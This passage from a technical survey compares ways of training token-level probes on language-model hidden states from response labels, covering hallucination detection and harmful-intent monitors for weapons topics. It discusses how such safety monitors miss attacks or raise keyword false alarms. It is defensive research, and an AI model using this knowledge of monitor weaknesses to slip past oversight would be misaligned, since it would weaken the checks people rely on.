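For any witness rate above zero, q rises with r, so the copied labels put the hidden states in the same order as true token labels would. What changes is how far apart the scores are:

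| Witness rate | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.497 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

At a witness rate of 1%, a state that is ten times more common among offending tokens than among other tokens scores 0.52, barely above the 0.5 of a state that carries no information. The scores still rank the states correctly, but a probe would need a great deal of data to learn the ranking. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) describes the general case, in which learning from bags of independent instances is as easy as learning from single instances with one-sided label noise, where only the positive labels can be wrong.

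Experiments by Carbonneau and colleagues support copying under similar conditions. They tested how well the methods classified single instances in 58 problems built from photographs, birdsong recordings and newsgroup posts. The two best methods were the support vector machine trained on copied labels and mi-SVM, which starts from copied labels and revises them. Both beat methods that optimize accuracy on whole bags. In another test with controlled witness rates, ordinary classifiers trained on copied labels matched the best multiple instance methods once the rate passed 50%. At the lowest rate, with one witness per bag, MI-SVM ranked instances better than those classifiers did.

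Several of these datasets come close to independence by design. The newsgroup bags are collections of posts on different subjects, so one post gives no information about the others in its bag. The tokens of a response are far from independent, and ordinary tokens in a false response can differ systematically from those in a true one. Some come after the error, and their hidden states contain information about it, while others just tend to appear in the same responses. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that if a negative instance often occurs alongside a positive one, a learner is likely to classify it as positive too. If a model usually begins its harmful answers with "Sure, here are the steps", a probe trained on copied labels will learn the phrase as a shortcut and give those words high scores, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

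### Medical tokens from document labels

The best evidence for copying labels to tokens in language data comes from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford wanted to keep a language model from learning about medicine, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge, by removing the relevant tokens from its training text. Removing whole documents would also have discarded useful text, so they needed a classifier for single tokens.

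Rathi and Radford derived token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, and 600 of these remained after quality checks. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. Tokens next to a medical token also counted if at least one medical feature was active on them, so the labels would cover phrases such as "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Rathi and Radford labeled 128,000 documents this way and trained linear probes on 8.2 million of the tokens.

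The probes read the hidden states of a small bidirectional language model, made up of one model that reads from left to right and another that reads from right to left, with 61 million parameters each. Trained on the token labels, such a probe reached an F1 score of about 0.88 on unseen web text. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and recall, the share of medical tokens that the probe flags.)

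Rathi and Radford then repeated the training with coarser labels. Claude Sonnet 4 labeled whole documents or whole sentences, and every token received the label of its document or sentence. Tested against the labels from the sparse autoencoder, these probes were only slightly worse than the one trained on token labels. They also used the probes to filter training data for language models of up to 521 million parameters. The filters trained on coarse labels were still effective but marginally worse than the one trained on token labels, and the gap widened as the models grew.

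One likely reason for the small gap is the high witness rate. About 50% of the tokens were medical in documents that a document-level classifier flagged as medical. The classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so at least seven in ten of the unflagged documents contained some. This violates the standard assumption that negative documents contain no positive tokens, but it does little damage if those tokens are few. If 5% of the tokens in unflagged documents were medical, a medical token would come from a flagged document with probability 0.69, and any other token with probability 0.10. Copied labels would then still separate the two kinds of token well.

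Another likely reason is that individual words often reveal a passage's topic. The word "catheter" is good evidence that a document is medical, so predicting the document's label from that token is nearly the same task as judging the token itself. This depends on the hidden states reflecting mostly nearby text. The bidirectional model can use words on both sides of a token, and if every hidden state clearly encoded the whole document's topic, the ideal probe would give "the" in a medical paper the same score as "catheter". Probes trained on copied labels can therefore localize worse as the hidden states become more informative about the whole response.

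The test is also somewhat lenient. The reference labels come from hidden states too, and Rathi and Radford describe them as noisy in systematic ways. Factual errors are harder to detect than medical vocabulary. A wrong year may be one token in 300, and "1936" is a correct date in many other answers, so the word itself is little help. The probe has to detect from the hidden state that the date is wrong in this answer, but copying the response's label to every token also marks the 299 tokens that aren't wrong as positive examples.

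## Max and top-k losses

Copied labels and mean pooling both spread a positive label over the whole response, even when only a few of its tokens are wrong. Max pooling scores the response by its highest-scoring token instead. Under the standard assumption, a bag's label is the largest of its instance labels, so its score can be the largest of its instance scores. Top-k pooling averages the k highest scores, and noisy-or pooling computes the probability that at least one token is positive.

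### Which tokens each rule trains

Let zᵢ be the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. The bridge answer, "It opened in 1936.", has logits of −2, −1, 0, 2 and 1, and its label is positive. The three rules give:

| Rule | Response probability | Bridge answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | σ(largest zᵢ) | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Top-2 | σ(average of the two largest zᵢ) | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T) | 0.99 | 0.01 |

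Top-k pooling is the same as max pooling when k is 1 and mean pooling when k is the number of tokens. Noisy-or treats the tokens as independent, so it multiplies their probabilities of being negative and subtracts the product from 1.

The rules differ most in which tokens they train. Write p for the response probability and Y for the label. Under max pooling, the slope of the loss is p − Y at the highest-scoring token and zero at every other. Top-k pooling gives each of the k selected tokens a slope of (p − Y)/k. Under noisy-or, token i of a positive response has a slope of −pᵢ(1 − p)/p. For the bridge answer:

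| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Top-2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Noisy-or | −0.001 | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.009 | −0.008 |

Max pooling trains the probe only on "1936", which is the right token here for a probe meant to detect wrong content. Top-2 pooling trains it equally on "1936" and the full stop. Noisy-or trains it on every token, but only slightly, because the response probability is already 0.99. But the same probe scores every token, so a training step on "1936" also changes the scores of tokens with similar hidden states.

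In a true response, training with max pooling lowers the highest token score. The true answer from the previous section, with logits of 2, −1, −1, −1 and −1, passed under mean pooling, but its loss under max pooling is 2.13. Once the first token's score has fallen far enough, another token becomes the highest and is lowered in turn. The loss is therefore small only when every token scores low, as the standard assumption requires. Noisy-or also lowers every token's score, but faster. Its loss for a true response is the sum of −log(1 − pᵢ) over all tokens, which equals the sum of the copied-label losses, so the two methods differ only on false responses.

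Max pooling is more sensitive than mean pooling to errors the grader misses. If the grader misses an error and labels the response true, the erroneous token may well have the highest score. Max pooling then applies the whole gradient to that token and trains the probe to ignore such errors, while mean pooling applies only 1/T of the gradient to it in a response of T tokens.

The maximum also tends to rise with response length. If the logits of ordinary tokens vary independently around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of 5 is about 0.2 on average, and the highest of 300 is about 1.9. A fixed threshold will therefore flag long clean responses more often than short clean ones. With mean pooling, by contrast, a single error becomes harder to detect as the response grows.

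### Why noisy-or fails on long responses

Noisy-or did much worse than max pooling in a speech recognition test, although it seems the most principled of the three rules because it turns the standard assumption into a probability and trains every token. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained networks on labels that listed which phonemes (speech sounds) occurred in a recording, but not when, and then used them to transcribe new recordings. The phone error rate was 41% with max pooling and 92% with noisy-or, which produced mostly blank output. A network trained on the phonemes in order had an error rate of 15%.

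The product in the formula causes this. One phoneme had a probability of about 0.02 in each of an utterance's 130 frames. Noisy-or turns this into 1 − 0.98¹³⁰, or about 0.93, so the loss was already small although no single frame gave the phoneme a high probability. In a 300-token response, a probability of 0.01 at every token would give a response-level probability of 0.95.

Noisy-or also penalizes false alarms too heavily. A false alarm usually covers several neighboring frames, and noisy-or counts each of them as separate evidence. In one case with seven such frames, Wang and colleagues calculated a loss of at least 48, compared with 15.5 under max pooling. Neighboring tokens in a response are correlated too, so a probe would face the same problem. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) points out that the product of many small numbers can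 also underflow to zero. Adding logarithms avoids the underflow but does not change which predictions the loss favors.

On recordings of vehicles and warning sounds, max pooling and noisy-or were almost equally good at identifying which sounds were present, with F1 scores of 50.1% and 49.6%. But the frame scores from noisy-or were too small to locate the sounds. Even with thresholds tuned on the test set, noisy-or located them less well than max pooling with thresholds tuned the same way.

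### The easiest error and the first choice

A probe trained with max pooling can stop learning too early. Suppose that the false biographies in a training set usually contain both an invented citation and a wrong date, and that the citation is easier to detect. Once the citation has a logit of 6, the loss for the response is about 0.002. The slope of the loss with respect to the date's logit is zero, however low that logit is. The probe classifies every training response correctly but never learns to recognize wrong dates.

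*Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (Ma, Luo et al., 2024) describes this problem for classifiers trained on bag labels. It distinguishes easy positive instances, which lie far from the decision boundary, from hard ones, which lie close to it. Once a classifier finds one easy instance in each positive bag, its loss is already low, so further training improves it little. It will then miss hard instances in those bags, and it may misclassify a new bag whose positive instances are all hard. In the example, such a bag would be a biography whose only error is a date. Including such biographies in the training set fixes this, because their loss stays high until the probe learns to detect the wrong date.

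The same mechanism can leave part of a single error undetected. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis* notes that max pooling tends to underestimate the size of objects in images, while average pooling overestimates it. *Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) attributes the underestimate to max pooling sending gradient only to the most distinctive part of an object. In audio, *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (2018) warns that a network trained with max pooling may detect one occurrence of a sound and miss others in the same recording.

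Max pooling does not always leave such gaps. In the speech experiment, it produced wide peaks that showed where each phoneme began and ended. But Wang and colleagues trained the whole network, and its recurrent layers could carry the error signal from one frame to its neighbors. Training a probe does not change the language model's hidden states, so whether the probe scores the rest of an invented name as highly as the token it trained on depends on how similar those states already are.

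Max pooling is also sensitive to initialization and generally unstable, according to McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018) in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*. They point out that the scores are essentially random at first, so each early update depends on a single, randomly chosen instance. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* also warns of unstable training and poor generalization when one instance receives all the credit.

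An early choice can then reinforce itself. Suppose that an untrained probe gives the full stop after "1936" a logit of 0.2 and the year a logit of 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that each training step raises only the selected logit, by the size of the loss's slope with respect to that logit. After three steps the full stop is at 1.26 and the year is still at 0.1. The gap has grown from 0.1 to more than 1, and the year may never be selected.

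Training on true responses corrects some of these choices. If the probe initially gives its highest score to "It", true answers to the same question that begin with "It" will push that score back down, because the hidden state there is identical. But no true answer contains the hidden state of a full stop that follows "in 1936". The probe can therefore reach a low loss by giving a high score to the full stop, the year or both, and its initial weights can decide which. Any of these outcomes detects the false answer, but a reader looking for the wrong word needs the year to have the high score.

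### HaMI: the top tenth of the tokens

HaMI, the top-k method of Niu and colleagues, scores each token with a network that has one hidden layer of 256 units, then averages the k highest scores. It sets k to a tenth of the response's length in tokens, rounded down, plus one. For responses under ten tokens, such as the five-token bridge answer, k is 1 and the rule reduces to max pooling. In the main experiments, answers averaged roughly 10 to 18 tokens, and k was usually 2.

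Training compares false responses with true ones. If s⁺ is the average of the selected scores in a false response and s⁻ the average in a true one, and neither is negative, the loss is

1 − s⁺ + s⁻.

With s⁺ = 0.8 and s⁻ = 0.3, the loss is 0.5. Training reduces the loss by raising the highest scores in false responses and lowering the highest scores in true ones. The tokens selected from true responses are hard negatives, which the probe currently scores as most like hallucinations.

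A second term adds the squared difference between the scores of neighboring tokens, (f(hᵢ) − f(hᵢ₋₁))², where f is the scoring network. Niu and colleagues argue that neighboring tokens should have similar scores because each token depends on the ones before it. The term also trains tokens that the top-k rule leaves out. But it works against sharp localization because it penalizes the contrast that would show a reader which word is wrong. If the scores in the bridge answer are its token probabilities, the squared differences add up to 0.24, and the jump from "in" to "1936" accounts for 60% of that.

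The 10% rule is effectively a guess at the witness rate, and it suits short answers better than long ones. In a 300-token biography, k is 31. If one wrong date has a logit of 9 and every other token has a logit of −1, the average of the top 31 is −0.68, only slightly above the −0.97 from mean pooling. The date raises the average by 10/k, and since k grows with the response, its effect shrinks as the response gets longer, as it does under mean pooling. If the date is the only error, the loss also trains the other 30 selected tokens as positives, even though they are correct.

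Niu and colleagues tested HaMI on four sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical BioASQ. They drew 2,000 training questions from each, of which about 1,900 remained after a second check of the labels. The full method also uses uncertainty. It samples several answers to the same question and computes P, the share that agree in meaning with the answer under test. It then multiplies every hidden state in that answer by 1 + P. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four datasets:

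| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe on the last token | 0.802 | 0.838 | 0.770 |
| HaMI without uncertainty | 0.812 | 0.853 | 0.814 |
| HaMI with uncertainty | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.834 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, HaMI's AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.883 without uncertainty weighting and from 0.774 to 0.903 with it. For two of the three models, the weighting raised AUROC by more than unweighted HaMI had gained over the last-token probe.

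The weighting multiplies every hidden state in a response by the same number, so it adds no information about which token is wrong. The results without it are therefore the relevant ones for a token probe. Niu and colleagues also compared adaptive selection with fixed positions while keeping the weighting. On TriviaQA and SQuAD with the two smaller models, choosing the top tokens beat using the last token by 0.7 to 3.0 points of AUROC. These gains in detection are modest, and they don't show whether the method selects the tokens that are wrong.

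### Taking the maximum of each feature

The embedding-based detector of Fujikawa and Sato applies the maximum to the features instead of the token scores. Token i has 256 features, uᵢ = ReLU(Wᵀhᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The response vector v holds the maximum of each feature over all tokens, and the response logit is w·v. Different features can have their maximum at different tokens, so the gradient from one response can pass through many of its tokens in a single training step.

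They support this design with a theorem about sparse bags. It compares two response logits, one from feature-wise max pooling and one from mean pooling of the same features, and asks how strongly each responds to small changes in the network's weights. Let s be the largest number of informative tokens for any feature. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- A feature and its gradient are exactly zero on every token that is not informative for it.
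- On informative tokens, the feature's value and the size of its gradient stay between fixed positive bounds.

For a positive response of T tokens, the squared gradient length under max pooling is then at least a constant times (T/s)² as large as under mean pooling. This is because max pooling takes its value from one informative token, so its gradient is at least the lower bound. Mean pooling adds at most s non-zero terms and divides by T, so its gradient is at most s/T times the upper bound. With 3 informative tokens in 300, the max-pooling gradient is about 100 times as long, up to a constant factor.

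The assumptions are strong for hidden states. If every token after an error contains evidence of it, s may be close to T, in which case the advantage disappears. Fujikawa and Sato also caution that a larger gradient at fixed weights does not prove faster training of a shared model. They train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients and so would cancel much of a uniform difference in gradient scale.

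The experiments covered the same four question sets and the same three language models as HaMI, which makes twelve settings. Fujikawa and Sato retrained HaMI on their own data, with up to 4,000 questions per dataset. Their average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.889 |
| HaMI without uncertainty | 0.825 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
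| HaMI with uncertainty | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| Mean pooling of features | 0.847 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Max pooling of features | 0.866 | 0.897 | 0.900 |

Feature-wise max pooling beat mean pooling in all twelve settings. The two detectors share an architecture and tuning budget, so this is good evidence for max pooling. But mean pooling of the learned features also beat HaMI without uncertainty in eleven of the twelve settings, and lost by 0.001 in the other. On the largest model, even the last-token probe had a higher average than HaMI.

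These answers averaged only 6 to 35 tokens, so a wrong name or year makes up a fair share of the response and averaging dilutes it little. HaMI trains on just a few tokens of each answer. The two detectors also use different losses and learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of top-k selection. Still, it shows that a method designed for sparse errors needs to be tested against a well-trained average. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also found mean pooling a strong baseline when one model's hidden states are used to check another model's answers. Mean pooling beat reading a single position in all 28 combinations of layer and checking model.

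For longer answers, Fujikawa and Sato used LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual text. They limited the answers to 256 or 1,024 tokens:

| Detector | 8B, 256 | 8B, 1,024 | 12B, 256 | 12B, 1,024 | 70B, 256 | 70B, 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.619 | 0.669 | 0.655 | 0.720 |
| HaMI without uncertainty | 0.683 | 0.818 | 0.672 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 0.783 |
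| Mean pooling of features | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.753 | 0.742 |
| Max pooling of features | 0.781 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.788 |

Feature-wise max pooling led in all six columns, and HaMI beat mean pooling in two. In the last column, the top-k average beat the mean by 4 points, as expected when errors are sparse. However, only 35 of the 981 training responses for that column were labeled hallucinated, and the grader, which had no reference answers, may have missed errors in texts of almost 1,000 tokens. HaMI's results also varied more between training runs. On the 8B model, its standard error over five runs was 0.024 to 0.029, compared with at most 0.003 for the two feature-pooling detectors. This may be because HaMI depends on its early token choices, but other differences in training could also explain it.

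Feature-wise max pooling yields no single score per token, which is a serious drawback for localization. Suppose the network has two features with weights of 1. "Opened" has the values 2 and 0, and "1936" has 1.9 and 3. The response vector is (2, 3) and the logit is 5. Crediting each token with the maxima it supplies gives "opened" 2 and "1936" 3, while running each token through the network alone gives 2 and 4.9. Training does not determine which method to use, and the first gives no credit to a token that comes a close second on every feature. Fujikawa and Sato leave localization to future work.

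Mean pooling does not have this problem because the final layer is linear, so the response logit is the average of the token scores w·uᵢ. The baseline that beat HaMI in eleven settings therefore also gives every token a score.

A network with a single feature would restore token scores under max pooling as well, but it would perform worse. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, max pooling had an AUROC of 0.833 with one feature and 0.924 with 256. Part of that gap comes from the larger network, since mean pooling also improved, from 0.770 to 0.896, with the same increase in features.

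Max pooling also works only on suitable features. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each raw hidden-state coordinate across tokens before applying the network, max pooling did worse than mean pooling in nine of the twelve settings. One explanation is that the maxima come from different tokens, so the network can't use relationships between coordinates within a token.

### Keyword spikes

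A probe that relies on its highest-scoring tokens can become a keyword detector. Harmful exchanges about biological weapons are full of pathogen names, so the probe can easily learn to give those names high scores. But a novelist asking for a believable name for a fictional disease may use similar words, and one high score is enough to flag the request. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that more harmless training examples do not fully solve this. Earlier probes trained on many harmless scientific conversations still raised such false alarms.

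The linear probe from He and colleagues averages the token logits over every window of 16 consecutive tokens. It then averages the K = 8 highest window averages and applies the usual cross-entropy loss to the result. They describe this as requiring several windows to support a harmful verdict together.

Selecting eight windows instead of one adds little protection against a single extreme token, because the windows overlap. Most tokens belong to 16 windows, so one extreme token can raise all eight selected windows. If that token has a logit of 9 and its surroundings have −1, each of those windows averages −0.375, and so do the top eight together. The averaging within each window suppresses the spike. Selecting eight windows mainly changes training by spreading the gradient over more tokens, since eight consecutive windows cover 23 tokens.

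This makes the method a poor fit for short factual errors, where the evidence is a brief spike in the probe's logits. If the surrounding tokens have logits of −1, a wrong year would need a logit of 15 to bring its window's average up to zero. The objective suits harmful passages that continue for a sentence or more.

He and colleagues add a penalty on the variance of the window scores in harmless exchanges, giving high-scoring windows more weight. For example, window logits of −2, −2, −2 and 2 have an ordinary variance of 3, but the penalty is about 4 before the method multiplies it by 0.01. Shuffling the windows would not change the penalty, because the formula does not use their positions, although the paper presents it as a way to make neighboring scores agree. HaMI's smoothness term, by contrast, compares neighbors directly.

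The penalty leaves out harmful exchanges because the evidence of harm may lie in separate places, such as a request and a later elaboration. Applying the penalty to all exchanges lowered the results on chemical weapons for all three language models.

The main comparison is with the probe of Cunningham and colleagues, which uses the same windows but weights their losses with a softmax. He and colleagues report that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, their method caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges in relative terms than strong earlier probes that work while the text is still being written. They also use a log-space AUROC, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale and so emphasizes the low rates that matter in deployment. On two biology test sets, the averages in percent were:

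| Objective | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-weighted windows | 65.35 | 60.87 | 70.53 |
| Top 8 windows | 78.83 | 77.72 | 82.87 |
| Top 8 windows with variance penalty | 82.15 | 80.47 | 84.62 |

Most of the gain comes from the top-k rule, and a smaller part comes from the penalty. On chemical weapons, the complete method improved on the softmax-weighted probe by only 1.7 to 2.8 points. Results improved from K = 4 to K = 8, then fell at K = 16.

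To test the effect of keywords directly, He and colleagues combined 64 biological terms with harmless contexts such as crossword clues, typo corrections and geography questions, and kept 448 clearly innocent prompts. Every probe and a language model fine-tuned as a classifier did worse on these than on the ordinary biology tests. The top-k probe beat the softmax-weighted one by 1.53 AUROC points on Llama and 2.66 on Qwen. The top-k probe still raised false alarms when players asked for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a disease. Long professional conversations full of technical terms also remained difficult, because their scores can stay high over many windows rather than at just one word.

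The advantage largely disappeared outside weapons topics. On six general datasets of high-stakes conversations, each tested with three language models, the method had the best log-space AUROC in only 3 of 18 cases, while mean pooling had the best in 5. The method's ordinary AUROC, averaged over the six datasets, was still the highest for every model, but by less than 0.3 points. He and colleagues suggest that these datasets define high stakes too loosely and that their conversations are too short, at about 300 tokens versus 3,000 in the weapons exchanges.

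## Softmax weighting and attention pooling

Mean pooling weights every token equally, and max pooling puts all the weight on one token. Softmax pooling and attention pooling fall between the two, taking a weighted average over the response with weights that differ from one response to the next. Softmax pooling computes each token's weight from its own score, while attention pooling uses a separately learned vector. The separate vector makes the probe more flexible but leaves it without one obvious score per token.

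### Letting the score set the weight

Let zᵢ be the logit of token i in a response of T tokens. Softmax pooling gives that token the weight

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_T/τ)),

and the response logit is the weighted average S = w₁z₁ + … + w_T z_T. The temperature τ controls how sharply the weights favor high scores. For the bridge answer, "It opened in 1936.", with its logits of −2, −1, 0, 2 and 1, the weights are:

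| Temperature | It | opened | in | 1936 | . | Pooled logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

As the temperature approaches zero, the pooled logit approaches the maximum, 2. As the temperature grows without limit, the weights even out and the pooled logit approaches the mean, 0.

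The softmax weights depend only on the ratio of the logits to the temperature τ, so doubling a linear probe's weight vector has the same effect on them as halving τ. If the logits spread out during training, softmax pooling therefore moves closer to max pooling even though τ stays fixed.

Raising one token's logit changes S in two ways. It raises that token's term in the average by wᵢ, and it also moves weight to the token from all the others. The second effect raises S if the token scores above the average and lowers S if it scores below. Differentiating gives

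∂S/∂zᵢ = wᵢ(1 + (zᵢ − S)/τ).

This is negative for any token whose logit is more than τ below S. In the bridge answer at temperature 1, that means any logit below 0.45, so the first three tokens qualify. The slope of the loss is ∂S/∂zᵢ times p − Y, where p is the response probability and Y the label. With a positive label, the slopes are:

| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
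| Temperature 1 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.007 | −0.187 | −0.024 |
| Temperature 5 | −0.027 | −0.046 | −0.071 | −0.153 | −0.106 |

A positive slope means that training lowers the logit. So at temperature 1, training on a false response raises the scores of "1936" and the full stop and lowers the other three further. None of the earlier pooling rules lowers the score of any token in a false response. The extra contrast helps localization if the high-scoring tokens are the ones that make the response false.

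But the push depends only on the score, so it also affects offending tokens that the probe doesn't yet score highly. In the earlier example of a false biography, if the invented citation has a logit of 3, the wrong date has a logit of 0, and the other tokens score too low to matter, softmax pooling at temperature 1 pushes the date's logit down with a slope of about 0.005, whereas max pooling would leave it unchanged.

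In a true response, the signs reverse. Training lowers the high logits and slightly raises the lowest ones until all of them lie within τ of the average. After that, it lowers them all.

### Evidence from sound recordings

*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* identified the same mechanism in sound-detection networks, but with weights based on probabilities instead of logits. In its *linear softmax*, each instance's weight is proportional to its probability yᵢ, and the pooled probability is y = Σyᵢ²/Σyᵢ. Training on a positive label lowers every instance probability that is below y/2. For the bridge answer, y is 0.66, so the probabilities of "It" (0.12) and "opened" (0.27) would both fall.

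The paper's *exponential softmax* weights each instance in proportion to exp(yᵢ). In a positive recording, training never pushes an instance's probability down, because no probability can be more than 1 below the weighted average. Logits have no such limit, so a softmax over logits can push low-scoring instances down or up, depending on the temperature.

To compare the rules, the paper trained one network design on about 50,000 ten-second clips, labeled only by which of 17 vehicle and warning sounds they contained. It tested the networks on 488 clips with marked times. The error rate below counts missed, spurious and confused one-second segments as a share of the true ones, so it can exceed 100%. All figures are percentages:

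| Pooling | Detection F1 | Localization precision | Localization recall | Localization F1 | Localization error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 45.3 | 49.0 | 27.7 | 35.4 | 84.7 |
| Average | 50.0 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 41.3 | 105.9 |
| Linear softmax | 49.5 | 45.6 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 84.3 |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5 | 38.2 | 48.6 | 42.8 | 100.6 |
| Attention | 49.2 | 36.8 | 44.2 | 40.1 | 102.5 |

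Four of the five pooling rules detect sounds about equally well, but the rules make different errors when locating them. Max pooling misses most of the segments that contain the sound. Average, exponential softmax and attention pooling flag too many segments that don't contain it. Only linear softmax keeps a reasonable balance between the two errors, as expected from the gradients.

Linear softmax's advantage was less clear with more data. With a larger network trained on over 2 million clips, the localization F1 of every rule except max pooling was between 45.4% and 46.8%, and linear softmax scored lowest in that range. It still had the lowest error rate, at 78.9%, compared with 92.0% for attention. *Power pooling* (2020) adds that linear softmax can't adapt to sounds of very different durations, and reports better results on two public datasets with an adaptive rule. All these experiments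 trained whole networks, whereas training a probe leaves the hidden states unchanged.

### Temperature and response length

Softmax pooling is also subject to dilution, to a degree that the temperature determines. If one token's logit is g above the others, which are all equal, its weight is

1 / (1 + (T − 1)exp(−g/τ)).

If one token's logit is higher than the others by g, and the others are equal, that token gets half the weight when g = τ log(T − 1), where τ is the temperature and T is the number of tokens. In a 300-token response, the required lead is 5.7 at temperature 1 and 28.5 at temperature 5. For a 300-token biography with one date at a logit of 9 and every other token at −1, the pooled logit is 8.87 at temperature 1. At temperature 5 it is −0.76, only slightly above the mean of −0.97.

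A moderate temperature, however, keeps the pooled logit from rising with response length as the maximum does. If the logits of ordinary tokens are independent and normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, the pooled logit of a clean response at temperature 1 settles near 0 as the response gets longer.

### Weighting the losses instead of the scores

Cunningham and colleagues also use a softmax, but they apply it to losses, with a separate loss for each position. The calculation starts by averaging the logits over the most recent M = 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed logit z̄_t at position t. Each smoothed logit then gets its own cross-entropy loss ℓ_t against the label of the whole exchange. The training loss is the weighted sum

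L = Σ w_t ℓ_t, with w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

and τ = 1. The sums start at position 16, so that every window is full. For an exchange shorter than that, the probe averages whatever tokens there are and makes one prediction.

With one-token windows, the weights for the bridge answer are the same as under softmax pooling. The loss is 0.28 if the label is positive and 1.73 if it is negative. Softmax pooling gives lower losses, 0.21 and 1.66, because cross-entropy is convex.

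The softmax weighting is designed for cases where a harmful and a harmless exchange share a harmless opening, and a plain per-token loss pushes the opening's scores towards 0.5. Suppose the harmful exchange has only two positions, an opening with a smoothed logit of −3 and a later window with a smoothed logit of 4. Because the label is 1, the opening's loss is 3.05. A plain average of the two losses would be about 1.5, almost all of it from the opening. The softmax gives the opening a weight of 0.0009, so it adds only 0.003 to the loss. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless in both exchanges while adding almost nothing to the loss.

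Cunningham and colleagues call the weighting asymmetric because it depends on the signed logit. A confident harmful prediction gets a large weight whatever the label, so a single false alarm in a harmless exchange produces a large loss. This suits a system in which one flag blocks everything that follows. They contrast this with weighting by the logit's size regardless of sign, which would penalize confident harmless predictions made before the harm appears. In the bridge answer, weights proportional to exp(|z|) would raise the positive-label loss from 0.28 to 1.03, and 0.74 of that would come from "It".

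Tokens with negative logits get negligible weight only if some other window scores much higher, because the weights always sum to one. The paper leaves out this condition. If a probe gives every window of a harmful exchange a logit of −3, all the windows have equal weight and the loss is 3.05. Training then raises the logits of every window, including those in the opening, and training on harmless exchanges has to bring the opening's logits back down. The method therefore starts to help with localization only once the probe scores some windows higher than others.

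The gradient of this loss contains two terms, because a change in a token's logit affects both its own loss and its weight. For the bridge answer with a positive label and one-token windows, the slopes with and without the change in weights are:

| Token | It | opened | in | 1936 | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights held fixed | −0.010 | −0.023 | −0.043 | −0.076 | −0.063 |
| Weights also differentiated | 0.011 | 0.010 | −0.008 | −0.173 | −0.055 |

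Training with fixed weights raises every token's score a little, whereas training with the full derivative lowers the scores of "It" and "opened", because reducing their weight lowers the loss by more than raising their scores would. The full derivative therefore separates tokens as softmax pooling does, but less strongly. It also has the same drawback, since a harmful passage that scores well below another in the same exchange gets little weight and so little training.

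When a probe is used to highlight text, the smoothing matters as much as the weights. Training constrains only the average score over each 16-token window, so every token in a window receives a sixteenth of the window's gradient, whether or not it is harmful. At inference, Cunningham and colleagues replace the window with an exponential moving average, which is γ times the new score plus (1 − γ) times the previous average. This requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

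A moving average also makes the harm appear later than it occurs. He et al. use γ = 0.1. If token logits jump from −3 to 3 at the start of a harmful passage, the average first rises above zero at the seventh harmful token. After a long passage ends, it stays above zero for six more tokens. This delay doesn't matter for a monitor that only has to stop the response, but a display that highlights the harmful text would start and end several tokens late. The unsmoothed token logits avoid the delay, although they are noisier and were never tested individually during training.

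In the ablation, smoothing or softmax weighting alone let fewer attacks through than the plain per-token loss, and using both let through the fewest. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones did worse. Cunningham and colleagues also tried using the highest probability so far as the prediction at each position. For the bridge answer, these predictions would be 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.88. This rule matches how a streaming monitor works, but each prediction trains only the highest-scoring position up to that point, which can make optimization difficult. A version that started with ordinary per-token predictions and gradually switched to the running maximum still did worse than the softmax-weighted loss.

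### Attention pooling

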